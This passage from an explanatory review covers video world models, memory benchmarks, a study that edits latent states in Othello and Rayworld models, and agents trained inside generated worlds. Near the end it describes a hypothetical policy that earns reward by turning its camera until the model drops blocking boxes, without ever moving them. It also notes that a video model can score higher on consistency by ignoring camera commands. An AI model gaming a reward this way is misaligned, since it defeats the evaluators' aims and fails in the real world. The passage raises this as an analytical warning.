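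| The same test, video generator Wan | Same task with a small and a large version of the model | The score for the state on return falls from 0.66 to 0.62 as the model grows from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters |

*WorldMemBench* (2026) includes repeated returns, which none of the seven earlier benchmarks it lists had. The videos in those benchmarks lasted about 2 to 60 seconds, too short to test the two minutes reported for Genie 4.

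LingBot-World has high consistency but the lowest camera precision of any controllable model (0.468). The two may be connected, because a model that turns the camera less than the user asked keeps more of the scene in view and has less to reconstruct. A model can therefore score higher on consistency by ignoring commands. The Wan result doesn't support the idea that larger models alone will solve the problem, though it compares only two sizes of one generator and the difference is small.

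Testing hidden change is harder still, because the judge has to know what should have happened. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) starts a process, such as a hand tipping the first domino in a row, and then blocks the view or turns the camera away. It scores separately whether the model carried out these instructions and whether the final state shows progress, plausible physics and a coherent scene. A row of fallen dominoes is easy to recognise as correct, but the right position for a ball that rolled behind a sofa among other moving objects is harder to judge. *World Observer* criticises benchmarks of this kind for relying on a vision-language model, which can rate whether the ball's new place looks natural but can't verify that the ball would really be there. *WorldMemBench* compared its own scores with human judgments. For static scenes, its metrics matched human preferences in 78.5%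 to 92.5% of video pairs, and for changing scenes the rank correlation was 0.73.

### Editing the state in Othello and Rayworld

These benchmarks evaluate only the generated images. In an October 2026 study, Brodjian and colleagues instead examined whether changing a model's latent state has the same effect as changing the true simulator's state. They used models small enough to test this exactly.

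The same transformer, with eight layers and 25 million parameters, was trained on one environment at a time. In the board game Othello, it read only the list of moves and predicted the next one. In Rayworld, two discs drift in straight lines across a flat space, and each frame is a row of 128 brightness values, one for each ray from a fixed observer. The model never received the Othello board or the positions of the Rayworld discs, although each determines what comes next in its environment.

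After 20 steps, Brodjian and colleagues changed one thing in the simulator, such as the colour of a token or the place of a disc, and computed the next observation. They then edited the latent state to match, in three ways. The first makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading to the new value. The second follows the gradient of an MLP probe. The third uses an inverse map, a network that learns the opposite task to a probe, from simulator state to latent state, and overwrites the latent state at one layer. Their main score compares the model's new prediction with the two possible worlds:

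$$\text{Edit Index}=\frac{d_{\text{unedited}}-d_{\text{edited}}}{d_{\text{unedited}}+d_{\text{edited}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{edited}}$ is the distance between the prediction and what the edited simulator shows, and $d_{\text{unedited}}$ is the distance between the prediction and what the original simulator shows. Both are measured only where the two simulators differ. The index runs from −1 (no effect) to +1 (a perfect edit). Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as a success if the index is at least 0.4 and the error over the whole output falls by at least a quarter.

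| Environment | Linear probe's score | Edit by linear probe | Edit by MLP probe | Edit by inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Simpler placement rule | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement rule, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement rule, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Standard Rayworld | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
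| Rayworld with vanishing discs | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |

The fourth row has a perfect probe score but the worst edit results. Without flipping, and with the standard rule for placing tokens, each square always receives the same colour. A probe can therefore recover the colours from the list of moves equally well on an untrained network. The model does not have to represent colour separately, so the edit has nothing to change. In standard Othello, captured tokens keep changing colour, and the model can hardly predict legal moves without computing the current board. Tests at each layer suggest that it computes the board about halfway through the network and then uses it to compute the next move.

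In Rayworld, probes read the positions of the discs well, but moving the latent state along the probe directions did not move the discs in the next frame. Using the inverse map did move them. When Brodjian and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers, they found a rough version of the next frame already forming there, and they conclude that the inverse map works by writing this rough frame. If they are right, the model produces the next frame by shifting its recent frames and refining the result, without ever forming one compact record of where the discs are.

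The version of Rayworld with vanishing discs comes closest to testing how a model handles an object that leaves the view. A disc disappears for 1 to 12 frames and then returns. In the other versions, an MLP probe did almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In this version, it scored 0.98 on the trained network and 0.87 on the untrained one, so training had taught the model to keep track of the hidden disc. The whole history stayed within the model's context, however, so the result doesn't show whether a model can keep track of an object, such as a door, that is no longer in its context.

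### When prediction requires a state

Brodjian and colleagues explain the contrast with the causal state, the smallest summary of the past that still gives the best possible predictions. Two histories $x$ and $x'$ belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same future observations under every series of future inputs $u$:

$$P(o_{>t}\mid x,u_{>t})=P(o_{>t}\mid x',u_{>t})\quad\text{for all }u_{>t}$$

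Grouping histories into causal states resembles bisimulation, with observations in place of rewards. Two histories might differ only in whether the door behind the player is open. If the player can turn round, the histories can lead to different observations, so the causal state has to include whether the door is open. If the camera never turns round, the histories are equivalent, and a model can drop that detail without predicting any worse. Training videos in which the camera seldom returns to a place would therefore do little to teach a model to retain what is behind the camera.

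One experiment tested the idea by rendering each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint. The model had to finalize its latent state before it received the next viewpoint, then draw the frame from that state alone. With 8 rays, this raised the index from +0.21 to +0.55 for edits by linear probe, and from −0.07 to +0.42 for edits by MLP probe. The gain was smaller with 128 rays, and it disappeared when the drawing step could also read the whole history.

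Unrestricted access to old frames lets a video model redraw the red door when the camera returns to it, but it also means that training no longer pushes the model to store the door in a form that someone could read or change. A longer context may therefore improve scores on revisits without making the model easier to inspect.

Old frames can also undo an edit. In standard Rayworld, a single edit by inverse map scored +0.61 on the next frame and −0.63 one step later, because the earlier frames all showed the disc on its old path and the model followed them. The edit lasted only when Brodjian and colleagues rewrote the whole history to match it, which they could do because Rayworld's motion is reversible. This would be harder for an irreversible process such as a burning candle.

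These models are far smaller than Genie, and all share one architecture. A large model trained on varied footage might need a more compact state, and a recurrent model might keep an edit to its state without needing a new history.

### Agents inside generated worlds

Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a step towards training and evaluating agents in a limitless supply of new worlds, and the company repeats this aim for Genie 4. Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave an early demonstration with SIMA, an agent for 3D environments. SIMA pursued goals in Genie 3 by sending navigation commands, but Genie 3 wasn't given the goals. This matters because a world model that is given the goal might generate a success that the agent's actions didn't bring about.

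In Genie 4's robotics example, a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the scene. If a caption describes a gripper lifting a cup, the video model may well draw the cup rising, even where a real gripper would slip. The video therefore illustrates the plan but is very weak evidence that the plan would work. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes the developer as saying that Gemini also "monitors and steers the scene" between the user's inputs. This steering may keep a story coherent, but it adds another influence on the outcome that is unrelated to physics.

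A policy trained in such a world can learn to exploit the model's errors to earn reward. Suppose that boxes block a robot's way to its charger, and that each time the robot looks away and back, the model has a 20% chance of omitting the boxes. Looking away up to ten times clears the path with a probability of 89%. The policy could learn to turn the robot's camera instead of moving the boxes, and would never reach the charger in a real room.

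Tests can underrate or overrate an agent when the model doesn't keep the simulated world consistent. If the model moves a key, an agent that correctly remembers where it left the key will fail, while an agent that searches every room from scratch will pass. An evaluator who checks only the agent, and not the simulated world, would rank the second agent higher.

Developers can avoid some of these inconsistencies by keeping episodes shorter than the model's memory and by storing scores, inventories and goals in ordinary code instead of in pixels. To support a claim about an agent's ability, they also need to test it in an environment that keeps its state independently of the model. Dreamer 4's diamond result deserves to be taken seriously because the agent found the diamonds in the actual game of Minecraft.
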